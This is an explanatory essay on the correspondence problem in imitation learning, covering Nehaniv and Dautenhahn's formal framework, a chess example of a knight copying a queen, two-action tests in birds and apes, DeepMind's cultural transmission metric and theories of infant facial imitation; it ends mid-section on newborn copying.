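# The correspondence problem in social learning: inferring an expert's policy from what can be observed

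## What is the correspondence problem?

The correspondence problem is the problem of turning another agent's observed behaviour into matching behaviour of one's own. It arises wherever there is social learning, meaning learning assisted by contact with others, and researchers who study animals, infants, robots and software have all encountered it. An imitator sees a body move and objects change, but to do the same it needs commands for its own body, and those commands are not part of what it observes.

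Suppose a walker who does not know a bog watches a local woman cross it. The walker is the learner and the woman is the expert, which here does not imply that she is teaching, since she may not know that anyone is watching. The walker can see where she stands at each moment, which way she turns, and whether the tussock sinks when she lands on it. The walker does not see what she sees, perhaps a line of old stakes that means nothing to a stranger. The walker also cannot see her muscle commands or her goal, which could be the far gate or a lost sheep. Her policy is hidden too. It is the rule that produced these steps and would have produced different ones if the water had been higher. The walker most needs to learn this rule, because the water may well be higher tomorrow.

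### The terms

Most recent work states the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A state, s, is the condition of the world at one moment, including the agent's own body. An action, a, is something the agent can do in that state, such as sending a command to a robot's motors. The transition dynamics, written T(s'|s,a), give the probability that the world moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Reward is a number that the agent receives as it acts, and an episode is one run of experience from a starting state to a stop.

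*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study, uses these terms and gives the standard formalism in its supplementary information. The value of a policy from a starting state is the expected sum of γ^t · r_t over the steps t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest value.

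A setting is partially observable when the agent's sensors report only part of the state. Settings with several agents are typically partially observable because no agent has access to the others' observations, actions, policies or rewards. The walker lacks nearly the same information. The walker observes only a sequence of transitions, each consisting of two successive states (s, s') without the action between them.

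### Two statements of the problem

The older statement comes from Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn, who began building a mathematical framework for imitation at the University of Hertfordshire in 1998. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, they describe the problem informally, roughly as follows. The expert starts in some state and passes through a series of subgoals, which may be states it reaches, actions it performs or effects it has on things. It may also react to events on the way. The learner has to find and carry out a sequence of actions with its own body that starts from a corresponding state and passes through corresponding subgoals.

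The learner must carry out the actions as well as know what to do, and its body may differ from the expert's. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn use "subgoal" for any state of affairs that serves the agent, without implying that anyone intends it. In this sense, a bacterium that follows a gradient towards food has a goal.

The informal statement does not define "corresponding". If a woman facing you raises her left arm, should you raise your left arm, or your right, as a mirror image would? If she opens a container to get at the chocolate inside, must you unwrap the paper without tearing it, or will any way of opening a similar container do? Each answer assumes a different correspondence, meaning a relation that pairs the states and action sequences of one agent with those of the other. An observer has to judge which relation is appropriate, and Nehaniv and Dautenhahn allow that the observer may be the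 expert, the learner or a bystander.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes the correspondence problem in two ways. In this work, a DeepMind team trained agents to learn a route from an expert in a simulated three-dimensional world and to keep following it after the expert had gone. In the introduction, the team describes the problem as psychologists do, as instantly translating the sight of someone else's movement into a movement of one's own. Later, when setting out the learning algorithm, the team equates solving the problem with inferring the expert's policy, which from the agent's standpoint "must be inferred online using only the transition dynamics of the environment".

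Taken literally the phrase is odd. Transition dynamics are laws of change, and a perfect knowledge of how mud behaves would not tell the walker where the local woman means to step. The phrase makes better sense if the expert counts as part of the environment. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, had their learners treat experts in exactly this way, and DeepMind built its task on their simpler grid version. Write a_L for the learner's action and a_E for the expert's. The changes that the learner meets then follow

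P(s' | s, a_L) = Σ π_E(a_E | s) · T(s' | s, a_L, a_E),

where the sum runs over everything the expert might do, T is the physics of the shared world and π_E is the expert's policy. (For the equation to hold, s has to include whatever the expert knows and the learner does not, such as the meaning of the stakes.) The learner sees samples from the left-hand side. The policy it wants is one factor on the right.

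The word "only" in DeepMind's phrase means that the agent never receives the expert's actions or observations, but it applies just to the encounter itself. During training, the team also used a sensor reading to score the network on how well it predicted the other player's position. The finished agent does not use this reading.

In the journal version, Bhoopchand and colleagues write more plainly that, after training, the agent can infer the expert's policy online using only "a single stream of experience". The stream is whatever reaches one agent during an episode, in order and only once. For example, they say a kitchen robot should cope immediately if somebody moves the spoons or a new chef arrives, without sending recordings to a central server for further training.

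### Recognising and matching

Both statements cover two separate tasks. Recognition is working out what the expert is doing, and matching is finding which of one's own actions would do the same. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2024) separates them in a list of the competences that imitation requires. Its example is a traveller from a rice-eating town who comes upon men baking hard bread in the communal oven of an Italian mountain village. To recognise what the bakers are doing, he has to follow their movements and understand their purpose, which he does only when the loaves come out. To match them, he has to work out how to make the bread himself, though he may have different flour, an electric oven and weaker arms.

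Neurologists have described people who can match an action without recognising it. Limb apraxia is an impairment of deliberate action after brain damage that is not explained by a basic sensory or motor fault or by a failure to understand instructions. Proietti, Pezzulo and colleagues (2026) simulate several forms of it in *Limb apraxia and active inference in the visuomotor pathways*. They cite a patient of Rothi and colleagues who could perform gestures on a spoken command but could not understand the same kind of gesture when somebody else mimed it. Patients with this condition, called pantomime agnosia, can still imitate the mimes they fail to recognise.

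*Reviewing the limb apraxia concept* describes the reverse case. One of three patients whom Bartolo and colleagues examined recognised and identified gestures well but could not properly produce meaningful ones, either on command or by imitation. Proietti and colleagues call this pattern procedural apraxia.

The deficits in these cases are partial. According to Proietti and colleagues, patients with pantomime agnosia still analyse the movement correctly and lose only its meaning, so much of recognition survives. Bartolo's patient imitated meaningless gestures normally and failed only with meaningful ones, so some route from seeing a gesture to performing it was intact. The evidence supports the modest claim that knowing what an action is for is neither necessary nor sufficient for copying it.

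In software, a designer can build learners that don't recognize goals at all and see how they do. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners that searched for rewards on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, for ten episodes beside an expert and then for ten alone. One type of learner combined its own preferences with a bias towards whichever step led closest to where it had last seen the expert. It made no guess about the expert's goals or beliefs. While the expert was present, these learners outscored even the best solitary learner.

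Learners that followed the expert could match it while it was present. After it left, those that had stored only a value for each action did worse than solitary learners of the same design, because they had relied on the expert and knew little about the rest of the grid. Those that had also learned a model of the grid's transitions kept improving. They ended up doing better than another type of learner, which did not follow the expert but added a fixed bonus to its own value for any action it saw the expert take in a given place.

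Recognition and matching become a single task under fairly strict conditions. The expert and the learner must have the same body, and the learner must be able to see the relevant state and know the dynamics. Suppose the command "north" moves any piece on a board up one square, and no other command does. When the learner sees the expert's piece move up one square, it can infer both that the expert chose "north" and that it should choose "north" itself to get the same result from the same square.

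If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, the inference fails even on this board, because a wind might have carried a piece that was standing still. *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning* (2016) gives this as the reason for assuming that the learner knows T. A learner that can revise its model of the dynamics can explain any transition by adjusting that model, so it has little chance of inferring the expert's policy.

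DeepMind's setting is close to the easy case for matching bodies. Expert and learner both control avatars in the same simulated physics, and both can walk, turn, jump and crouch, so there is no need to match different body parts, such as a human limb and a dolphin's tail. This largely removes the bodily part of the problem and leaves the learner to infer the expert's policy. A description of policy inference can therefore seem to cover the whole correspondence problem.

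Roboticists often use the term for the part of the problem that DeepMind's setting leaves out. *DIRIGENt* (2025), a paper on robots that imitate human demonstrations, describes the correspondence problem as the challenge of creating a mapping between a human body and a robotic one. Two papers that report progress on "the correspondence problem" may therefore have very little in common.

### Recorded actions, and when the inference happens

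Ordinary imitation learning avoids much of the difficulty by changing what the learner receives. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines the task as approximating the expert's policy from a dataset that the expert provides. Each entry may be a state–action pair (s, a), a triple that adds the next state, or a pair of states with no action. With state–action pairs, the simplest method is behavioural cloning, which fits a function from states to actions, much as one would train a program to label photographs. The learner doesn't need to infer what the expert did at each step, because these pairs already include the expert's actions.

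Even when the expert's actions are recorded, the learner's body may differ from the expert's. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020) points out that a cloned mapping works for the learner only if its embodiment is similar to the expert's. Teleoperation also avoids this problem. The human demonstrator drives the robot's own limbs, so the recorded commands already suit its body, and Stefik and Price note that no adjustment for different limbs is necessary.

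*A survey of robot learning from demonstration*, an older paper by Argall, Chernova and colleagues, divides the problem into two questions, according to the DSD wiki's summary. Does the dataset contain the exact states and actions that the teacher experienced? And are those the states and actions that the robot would observe and execute? If both answers are yes, there is no correspondence problem. For the walker at the edge of the bog, the answer to the first question is no, and if the local woman has much longer legs, the answer to the second is also no.

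Many experts' actions are never recorded. For example, nobody logs the muscle commands of a woman crossing a bog, or of the people in a video. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal and Mehta, 2025) surveys methods that use only the expert's states. The learner again lacks the expert's actions, but this alone does not put it in DeepMind's position, because timing also matters.

In offline inference, the learner has the whole record before it must act, as when someone spends a winter studying drone footage of a crossing. It can go over the same step many times, adjust its parameters after each pass, and use the end of a demonstration to interpret the beginning. In online inference, the learner must act while the evidence is still arriving one step at a time, as when a walker on the crossing wants to reach the gate before dark. The learner's network weights stay fixed, so it has to hold anything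 it works out about this particular expert in memory.

Whether a learner is given the expert's actions is independent of whether it learns online or offline. The drone footage doesn't show the actions, even though its owner has all winter to study it. A driving instructor who calls out every pedal and gear change as she makes it supplies her actions online.

Online inference can also depend on a lot of earlier learning. DeepMind's agent trained for a long time with scripted experts, and in one representative run social learning first emerged after about 100 hours. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe this as amortising imitation, because the slow training happens once and the agent can then learn from a new demonstration in seconds, even on a task it has never met. The agent cannot watch that demonstration again, and if it has only been following the expert, its score falls almost to zero as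 soon as the expert leaves.

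## What counts as solving it?

Whether an agent has solved the correspondence problem depends on what it had to match. An agent that keeps pace with an expert but then scores almost nothing alone has matched where the expert went and when. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn made the required match an explicit part of the problem, so people who disagree about whether a learner succeeded can at least identify the quantity they disagree about.

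### The formal statement

The formalism describes the learner by a set X of possible states and a set Σ of elementary actions, and the expert by corresponding sets Y and Δ. Opening a box counts as a change of state. Σ* is the set of all finite sequences of the learner's elementary actions, and Δ* is the same for the expert. The formalism uses sequences because the learner may need several actions to match one of the expert's, as when a child has to climb into and out of a ditch that a tall man steps over.

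A correspondence then consists of two relations, which are simply lists of pairs. Φ pairs states of the learner with states of the expert. Ψ pairs action sequences of the learner with action sequences of the expert. Together they must satisfy one condition:

if (x, y) ∈ Φ and (s, t) ∈ Ψ, then (xs, yt) ∈ Φ.

Here xs is the state the learner reaches by performing the sequence s from state x, and yt is the state the expert reaches by performing t from y. In words, corresponding actions from corresponding states lead to corresponding states. The lists can pair one item with many. They can also leave items out, so a robot without legs can still copy a wave of the arm.

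The condition is weak because a trivial correspondence can satisfy it. If we declare that every state of the learner corresponds to every state of the expert, the condition holds whatever the two of them do, even if the learner is asleep while the expert builds a boat. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn accept that many correspondences will exist between any two agents, and they add an error measure, d, to separate the good ones from the useless ones.

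In the full statement, the learner divides the expert's behaviour into k stretches, t₁ to t_k, which take the expert from its starting state y₀ through the states y₁ to y_k. The learner has to find a Φ and a Ψ, start from a state x₀ that corresponds to y₀, and perform stretches of its own, s₁ to s_k, which take it through x₁ to x_k. It should do so in the way that makes this sum as small as possible:

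Σ d((yᵢ, tᵢ), (xᵢ, sᵢ)), for i from 1 to k.

(Here Σ denotes a sum, not the set of actions.) For each stretch, d increases as the learner's actions, or the resulting state, depart further from the expert's. It may ignore either the states or the actions. It may also heavily penalise missing one important subgoal and penalise nothing else. The granularity, k, is the number of points in the behaviour that are compared. When k = 1, only the overall outcome counts.

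### A knight copies a queen

Chess pieces suit this formalism well because they share a board but move differently. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn mention a knight that tries to follow a queen's three-move zig-zag. Placing such a zig-zag on specific squares helps show what d and k do.

The queen starts on c1 and moves diagonally to e3, then to c5, then to e7. The knight also starts on c1. It jumps two squares along a row or column and one square to the side. Let the knight's state correspond to the queen's when both have reached the same square, and let the error between two squares be the number of columns plus the number of rows that separate them. Consider three attempts:

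- The wide route takes four jumps, to e2, f4, g6 and e7.
- The jump-for-jump route answers each queen move with a single jump in the same general direction (up and right, up and left, up and right), landing on d3, c5 and e6.
- The twelve-jump route stops exactly where the queen stopped, but needs four jumps for each of her moves. It goes e2, f4, d5, e3, then c4, b6, d7, c5, then d3, f4, g6, e7.

Scoring by the end state alone means setting k = 1 and comparing the last square with e7. The wide route and the twelve-jump route have no error, and the jump-for-jump route ends one square away from e7.

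Scoring by every stop means setting k = 3. The jump-for-jump route misses e3 by one, hits c5 and misses e7 by one, for a total of 2. The twelve-jump route still has no error. For the wide route, we have to choose which of its squares to compare with which stop. The choice with the lowest total error compares e2 with e3 (an error of 1), f4 with c5 (an error of 4) and e7 with e7 (no error), for a total of 5.

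Scoring by moves ignores the squares and adds one point for each queen move that the knight doesn't match with a single jump in the same general direction. The jump-for-jump route scores 0. The wide route scores 2, because it matches the first move but then goes right where the queen went left and uses two jumps for the third move. The twelve-jump route matches none of the three moves and scores 3.

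| Attempt | End state only (k = 1) | Every stop (k = 3) | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide route | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Jump-for-jump route | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Twelve-jump route | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The three routes rank differently on each measure. By moves, the jump-for-jump route comes first and the twelve-jump route last. By stops, the twelve-jump route comes first and the wide route last. By end state, the jump-for-jump route comes last.

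No choice of jumps could have avoided the conflict. A knight changes square colour with every jump, while a queen moving diagonally stays on the same colour. A knight that matches each of the queen's three moves with one jump therefore cannot end on e7, the queen's final square.

### What the simulations found

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Learning How to Do Things with Imitation*, ran contests of this sort on a computer. A queen demonstrated a sequence of moves, and each of the other pieces except the pawn tried to copy it. Each learner followed a greedy rule. It chose the legal move that brought it closest to its current subgoal, and repeated this until it reached the subgoal or no single move would bring it closer. Then it turned to the next subgoal.

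On the zig-zag above, this rule can produce the jump-for-jump route but not the twelve-jump route, because a knight next to its target has to move away before it can land there. The published knight did about as well on a different demonstration, reaching one of three subgoals and coming within one square of the other two. A bishop that tried to follow every square of the queen's path visited all the squares of its own colour but could not finish, because the last square was the other colour.

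Changing the distance formula changed the paths the copies took. When the king's error was the sum of the column and row differences, its path resembled the queen's. When the error was the larger of the two differences, the king strayed from her path but still reached every subgoal, because a diagonal step towards a distant square in the same row reduces that error as much as a straight one. Changing the granularity had a more obvious effect. A rook whose only subgoal was the final square skipped the stops it had made when every stop was a subgoal.

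In *Imitation With ALICE*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002) gave the learners a memory. The ALICE mechanism builds a library of correspondences that lists, for each queen move, sequences of the learner's own moves that might substitute for it. The learner also searches its recent moves, two to four at a time, for combinations that happened to have the same effect as a queen move already in the library. A knight can then discover how to reach the square next to it, which the greedy rule never finds.

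In the main experiments the queen wandered at random for 3,000 moves, which the learners received as 300 sequences of ten. The team used two scores. The displacement score measures how much of the distance to each subgoal the learner closed, and the subgoal score is the share of subgoals that it reached exactly. With the greedy rule alone, the knight averaged below 80% on displacement and below 20% on subgoals. These are two scores for the same behaviour. (The jump-for-jump route shows how they come apart. It closes 75%, 100% and 75% of the distance to its three subgoals, an average of 83%, and reaches one subgoal in three.)

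With the library, the knight became almost perfect on both scores. The remaining failures seemed to occur near the edges, where a stored sequence would have taken the knight off the board. The twelve-jump route has the same problem, because repeating the first four jumps from c5 would need a ninth row. When the team moved the contest to the middle of a 100-by-100 board, the failures disappeared.

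The king and the rook scored perfectly without any library, although their trails differed from the queen's and from each other's. The library did not noticeably help the bishop, which cannot enter half the squares and already got as close as it could with the greedy rule. So a score can be low because the learner's body makes a perfect match impossible, and in that case more learning will not raise it. Anyone comparing learners with different bodies should first work out the best score each body allows.

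### Kinds of copying as choices of d and k

Animal behaviour researchers have many names for kinds of copying and have long disputed the boundaries between them. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn derive several of these kinds by varying the error measure and the granularity.

If d counts only actions, the learner that does best is a mimic, such as the jump-for-jump knight. If d counts only states, the learner that does best is an emulator, which may use any means to reproduce the changes the expert brought about. The twelve-jump knight emulates the queen at every stop. Goal emulation uses a low granularity and requires a match only with the goal that somebody attributes to the expert. If the queen's goal was to reach e7, the wide route is perfect goal emulation. Imitation is the most demanding category in this scheme, since actions and states must both match at a high granularity, including the subgoals.

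In stimulus enhancement, an animal becomes interested in an object because it saw another animal handle it. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe this as matching states only, at low granularity. The learner ends up at the same object as the expert, but the rest of its behaviour can differ.

Whether a robot has successfully copied a man painting a wall depends on how success is measured. Alissandrakis and colleagues point out that the robot could repeat his brush strokes exactly, or emulate him by throwing a bucket of paint at the wall, provided the paint covers it evenly. If the measure counts only actions, the robot could also get a perfect score by repeating his strokes exactly while standing too far away for the brush to touch anything.

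An error measure describes which features of two behaviours agree, whereas a term like stimulus enhancement is also a claim about why they agree. This limits the scheme in a way that matters for the experiments below. A bird might go to a box because it saw another bird there, then work out by itself that the lid comes off most easily with an upward pull. If the first bird also pulled upwards, a measure based on actions will record successful copying. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn say that their framework is independent of the mechanism, so it takes an experiment to find out whether watching caused the match.

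### Does the observer decide?

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn write that judging a match "seems to be very much a subjective issue", and they deny that any absolute threshold divides success from failure. They imagine a species of bird that learns an ultrasonic call from a dog whistle. People can't hear the call unaided, so they need equipment that lowers the pitch to tell whether it resembles the whistle.

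This example shows less than they need, because the first listener lacks information and would presumably defer to the second. A harder case is one where two observers have seen everything and still disagree, and their earlier work with Alissandrakis provides one. Most judges would say that someone who walks straight to the spot where a dance teacher finished has not copied the dance, but that someone who paints a wall in a different order from a house painter has copied everything anyone cares about. The judges apply different measures in these cases, and observing the dancer or the painter further would not make them apply the same one.

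Once d and k are fixed, the score is not arbitrary. The jump-for-jump route has an error of 2 over its three stops, no matter who calculates it. The choice of d and k can also be criticized if it serves its purpose badly. For example, a robot scored only on its wrist movements can score well and still leave the walls dry.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn also suggest a way to make the choice of error measure depend less on the observer's judgement. A researcher can treat each measure as a hypothesis about the learner, build a model of the learner with each one, and see which model best predicts the learner's behaviour. If an animal keeps achieving the expert's final result by routes that the expert never used, a model that counts only results will predict its behaviour better than a model that counts movements. An observer who insists that the animal was trying to copy the movements will then probably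 be wrong.

The main danger is choosing the criterion after watching the attempt. Someone free to pick Φ, Ψ and d at that point can make almost anything count as a match, as the sleeping man and the boat show. Fixing the criterion first and then applying it to demonstrations that weren't used to choose it guards against this. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn note that a correspondence may work for one behaviour and fail for others, while a good, detailed one keeps producing matches in many situations. A correspondence contrived to fit a single case is unlikely to produce matches on new demonstrations.

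### The two-action test

Dawson and Foss published the best-known experimental answer to the problem of mechanism in 1965. They studied budgerigars removing the cover from a food dish. According to Mottley and Heyes's *Budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus) Copy Virtual Demonstrators in a Two-Action Test*, a demonstrator either edged the cover off with its beak, lifted it off with its beak or dislodged it with its foot. Each of the five birds that watched then used the method it had seen.

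In the usual version of the test, some learners watch an expert use one method on an object, and the others watch an expert use a second method on the same object. Each learner then gets the object to itself, and the experimenter counts how often it uses each method. If learners tend to use the method they saw, watching must have affected their choice.

The strength of the design is that both groups have nearly the same experience. Heyes and Saggerson (2002), in *Testing for imitative and nonimitative social learning in the budgerigar*, go through the rival explanations for a test of their own, in which birds could remove a stopper from a food box by pulling it up or pushing it down:

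- Social facilitation means that the presence or activity of another animal makes the learner more active. Both groups had company.
- Stimulus enhancement draws the learner to the object. Both groups saw a bird handle a stopper.
- Local enhancement draws the learner to traces that the expert left behind. The experimenter wiped the box and changed the stoppers.
- Observational conditioning teaches the learner that the object goes with food. Both groups saw a bird remove a stopper and then eat.

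None of these would make one group pull and the other push. Neither would individual learning, because the birds got food for removing a stopper in either direction.

Heyes and Saggerson used two stoppers, one blue and one black, and each demonstrator removed only one. Researchers can therefore apply two error measures in a single experiment. A bias towards the demonstrated direction suggests that the learner copied the movement, while a bias towards the demonstrated stopper suggests only that the demonstrator drew the learner's attention to it.

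If the groups differ, the learners may have copied pulling, pushing or both. Suppose that birds that saw pulling pull the stopper out 70% of the time, and birds that saw pushing pull it out 40% of the time. If birds that saw neither also pull it out 40% of the time, only seeing the pulling had an effect. Mottley and Heyes therefore added a control group that saw a bird feeding from the box but never saw it remove the stopper.

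A larger problem is that the test often fails to exclude emulation. The stopper moves up when a bird pulls it and down when a bird pushes it, so a learner could have noticed only how the stopper moved and then moved it that way by whatever means came naturally. Heyes and Saggerson thought this unlikely in their case but could not rule it out. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, argue that many studies of great apes have the same fault, and that "two-actions/two-results task" would be a more accurate name for the method.

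The remedy is to separate the action from its result, and Tennie and colleagues list several ways to do this. An experimenter can show an action that has no result, such as a gesture. An experimenter can also show the result without anyone acting, such as a lid that seems to open by itself, which researchers call a ghost control. Or the expert can get the result by an action the learner cannot perform. Tennie and colleagues used this last method in their own experiment, in which chimpanzees could raise a peanut in a tube by adding water. Some saw a person pour the water from a bottle, but they had no bottle and would have had to spit, so any that succeeded could not have copied the pouring.

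Birds offer a neater case in theory, because a pigeon can press a treadle by pecking it or by stepping on it, and the treadle moves the same way each time. Emulation therefore cannot explain a preference for either action. But Heyes and Saggerson point out that birds kept in groups learn to associate the sight of pecking with food. If the treadle then becomes a sign of food too, the learner will peck at it, as it does at anything it associates with food, and will appear to have copied. It would be stronger evidence of copying if birds that had watched stepping then stepped more than untaught birds.

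The original result was also hard to reproduce. Galef, Manzig and Field (1986), in *Imitation learning in budgerigars*, failed at first, and after tightening the procedure found only a brief, marginally significant effect. Heyes and Saggerson later obtained a longer-lasting effect with their stoppers. The test's logic does not depend on whether budgerigars in particular pass it, and researchers now use it on many species.

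DeepMind's team applied it to artificial agents. In their task, GoalCycle3D, an agent earns reward by repeatedly visiting coloured spheres in a certain order, and the reverse order earns the same reward. The expert demonstrates one direction, and the test records what percentage of the agent's complete correct cycles go the same way. Their best agent matched the expert every time. An agent that merely started experimenting by itself whenever it saw another player would do better with one present than alone, but it would have no reason to prefer the expert's direction.

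### The cultural transmission metric

The two-action test shows whether information passed from expert to learner. It doesn't show how much good the information did, or whether the learner kept it. For that the DeepMind team defined a score called the cultural transmission metric, or CT:

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E.

E is the expert's total score in an episode. The three A's are scores of the same agent on the same task under different conditions. In A_full the expert stays for the whole episode, in A_half it leaves halfway through, and in A_solo it is absent. Subtracting A_solo removes what the agent could have scored without help, and dividing by E puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. The first term measures the benefit of an expert that stays, and the second the benefit of one that leaves halfway. The team measures CT on tasks that the agent never met in training,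 because otherwise an agent might score well by repeating a memorised route.

In GoalCycle3D, a player gets +1 for entering a sphere in the correct order and −1 for entering a wrong one, and its first sphere always earns +1. Suppose the expert enters 20 spheres correctly, so E = 20, and consider three agents.

The first ignores the expert and works out the order by trial and error, scoring 12 in each condition. Both numerators are 12 − 12, so CT is 0. An agent that scored 0 in all three conditions, or 25 in all three, would also have a CT of 0, so a CT of 0 can't be used to judge competence. When Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent on a simple version of the task, its score rose throughout, but its CT rose as it learned to follow and remember, then fell back towards 0 as it learned to find the order without help.

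The second agent follows the expert perfectly and remembers nothing. It scores 20 when the expert stays, 10 when the expert leaves halfway, and 0 when it is alone. Its CT is ½ · 20/20 + ½ · 10/20 = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

The third follows perfectly and then continues at the same rate. It scores 20, 20 and 0, so its CT is ½ · 20/20 + ½ · 20/20 = 1. An agent could exceed 1 if it lost points through mistakes when alone, or if it ran the cycle faster than its teacher.

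The middle value causes trouble. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* warns that CT does not distinguish well between perfect following and a mixture of imperfect following and imperfect recall. A little algebra shows why. Let f be the agent's rate of scoring beside the expert, as a fraction of the expert's own rate, and let r be the same fraction after the expert has gone. Assume that the agent earns nothing alone. Then A_full = fE and A_half = ½fE + ½rE, and the formula reduces to

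CT = (3f + r)/4.

The perfect follower with no memory has f = 1 and r = 0, which gives 0.75. An agent with f = 0.8 and r = 0.6 also gets (2.4 + 0.6)/4 = 0.75, even though it keeps most of its performance when the expert leaves and the follower can't do the task alone. In the example with 20 spheres, this second agent would score 16 with the expert present throughout and 14 with the expert present for half.

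Following also counts three times as much as recall in CT, because it contributes to both terms of the metric and recall contributes to only half of one. An agent with no memory can therefore reach a respectable CT. Anyone interested in recall needs separate scores from before and after the expert leaves. The DeepMind team reports such scores, along with a normalised score that divides what the agent earns in a whole episode, half of it alone, by what the expert earns in its half. In the notation above, this score is f + r. It is 1 for the pure follower and 1.4 for the mixed agent, so it distinguishes the two agents that CT does not.

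CT also doesn't measure how the agent earned its reward. An agent that watched the expert run the cycle clockwise and then ran it anticlockwise would have the same CT as one that ran it clockwise, which is one reason to use the two-action test as well. The metric is valid only if the expert is worth copying. If the expert visits the spheres in a wrong order, E can fall to zero or below, and the ratio becomes meaningless. An agent that faithfully reproduced the wrong route, as Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent did, would score terribly despite copying the expert accurately.

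### Comparing policies

None of these measures quite tests whether the learner has inferred the expert's policy, which also covers situations that the demonstration did not include. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe a child who watches a teacher do some subtractions and then solves similar but not identical ones for the first time. The child writes different digits and gets different answers, but it has clearly learned from the teacher, and the correspondence between them lies in the rule they both apply.

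DeepMind measures CT on tasks that are new to the agent, but the spheres stay in the same places after the expert leaves. The agent may have inferred a rule about the order of the colours, or it may only have memorised a path, and Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not distinguish these possibilities. They propose moving the spheres when the expert leaves, while keeping the order the same. The agent would then go to the spheres' new positions if it had learned the order, or to their old positions if it had memorised the path.

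Comparing policies in new situations is the most demanding criterion, but an experimenter can try only a few of the possible situations, and two policies that agree in all of these may differ in the next. A learner can also score badly for acting sensibly. For example, a child who has watched a tall man step over a ditch should not try to step over a wider one, even if the man would.

| What has to match | An example of such a score | What it would miss |
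|---|---|---|
| Same actions | Knight jumps compared with queen moves | Whether the actions achieved anything, as with perfect brush strokes that never touch the wall |
| Same states | Stops on e3, c5 and e7 | How the learner got there, and whether it could cope if the route were blocked |
| Same result | The final square, or an open food box | The method, even where the method is the point, as in a dance; whether the learner would have found the result alone |
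| Same reward | CT | Which of several equally good solutions the learner used; faithful copying of a mistaken expert |
| Same policy in new situations | Choices after the spheres have moved | Differences in situations that nobody tried; good reasons for a learner with another body or other aims to act differently |

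## How do people and animals match what they see to what they do?

A child who copies a wave can look at her own hand and compare it with the one she saw. She can't check a smile this way, because she can see the other person's face but can only feel her own. This makes facial gestures the hardest case of the correspondence problem between similar bodies.

Unlike adults, newborns haven't had years of mirrors, photographs and other people's reactions to learn from. Froese, Lenay and Ikegami (2012), in *Imitation by social interaction?*, call newborns' copying of faces the "strong correspondence problem". A newborn that could copy whatever face it saw would have to be born with some pairing of seen and felt movements. If newborns can't copy faces, children may learn the pairing later. Much of the debate has therefore been about whether babies stick out their tongues at people who stick out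 theirs.

### Where the mapping might come from

The psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore proposed that the ability to match seen movements to one's own is innate. In their theory, active intermodal mapping, a baby who sees someone stick out their tongue encodes the position of the tongue relative to the lips, roughly as "tongue beyond lips". It encodes the felt position of its own tongue and lips in the same terms. It then moves, compares what it feels with what it saw, and corrects itself until the two match. The baby doesn't need to see its own face, because the code isn't specific to sight or touch.

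Practice in the womb could teach a baby which of its movements produce which arrangements of its body parts. Jones (2012), in *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence*, points out that it could not teach the baby to recognise those arrangements in somebody else, because a fetus never sees anybody. The baby would have to inherit that ability. The theory predicts that newborns will copy a range of gestures, if they can already make the movements.

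Cecilia Heyes, who also worked on the budgerigar experiments, proposed in 2000 a theory called associative sequence learning, in which people learn to match what they see to what they do by the same process of association that makes a dog salivate at a dinner bell. When a baby watches itself clench its fist, its brain sends the command to clench while it sees a clenched fist. Repetition links the two, so seeing anybody's clenched fist then tends to activate the command. To copy a longer action, the learner combines movements it has already linked to sights, in the order it sees them.

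Under the theory, a sight and an action become linked only if one predicts the other, a relation called contingency. A man who happens to scratch his ear as a colleague sneezes doesn't start scratching whenever he sees a sneeze, because his scratching does not predict sneezes. For faces, a child has to get this contingency from mirrors, from parents who copy her expressions, from people who do the same thing at the same time, or from a sound that accompanies the action both when she does it and when she sees it. The theory predicts that copying will depend on experience, and that the wrong experience could train people to do something other than what they see.

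Ideomotor theory treats imitation as a by-product of how people control their own actions. Bunlon, Marshall and colleagues (2015) explain in *Influence of Action-Effect Associations Acquired by Ideomotor Learning on Imitation* that people store actions by their perceivable effects. When someone presses a light switch, the command to the finger becomes linked with what follows, including the feel and sight of the finger moving and the light coming on. The link works in both directions, so thinking of the effect, or seeing someone else produce it, calls up the command.

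In ideomotor theory too, the mapping comes from experience, and faces pose the same difficulty as for Heyes, since people don't see their own faces when they smile. But ideomotor theory also counts distant results as effects, so it predicts that people will sometimes reproduce a result and get the movement wrong. *Imitation of action-effects increases social affiliation* (Dignath, Born and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Bekkering and colleagues in which preschool children copied an adult who reached for one or both ears. The children were very good at touching the correct ear but had trouble choosing the correct hand, especially when the adult moved only one hand.

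### Do newborns copy faces?

In 1977 Meltzoff and Moore reported that babies between 12 and 21 days old copied three facial gestures and one hand gesture. Their first experiment had only six babies. Some later teams found the effect and others did not.

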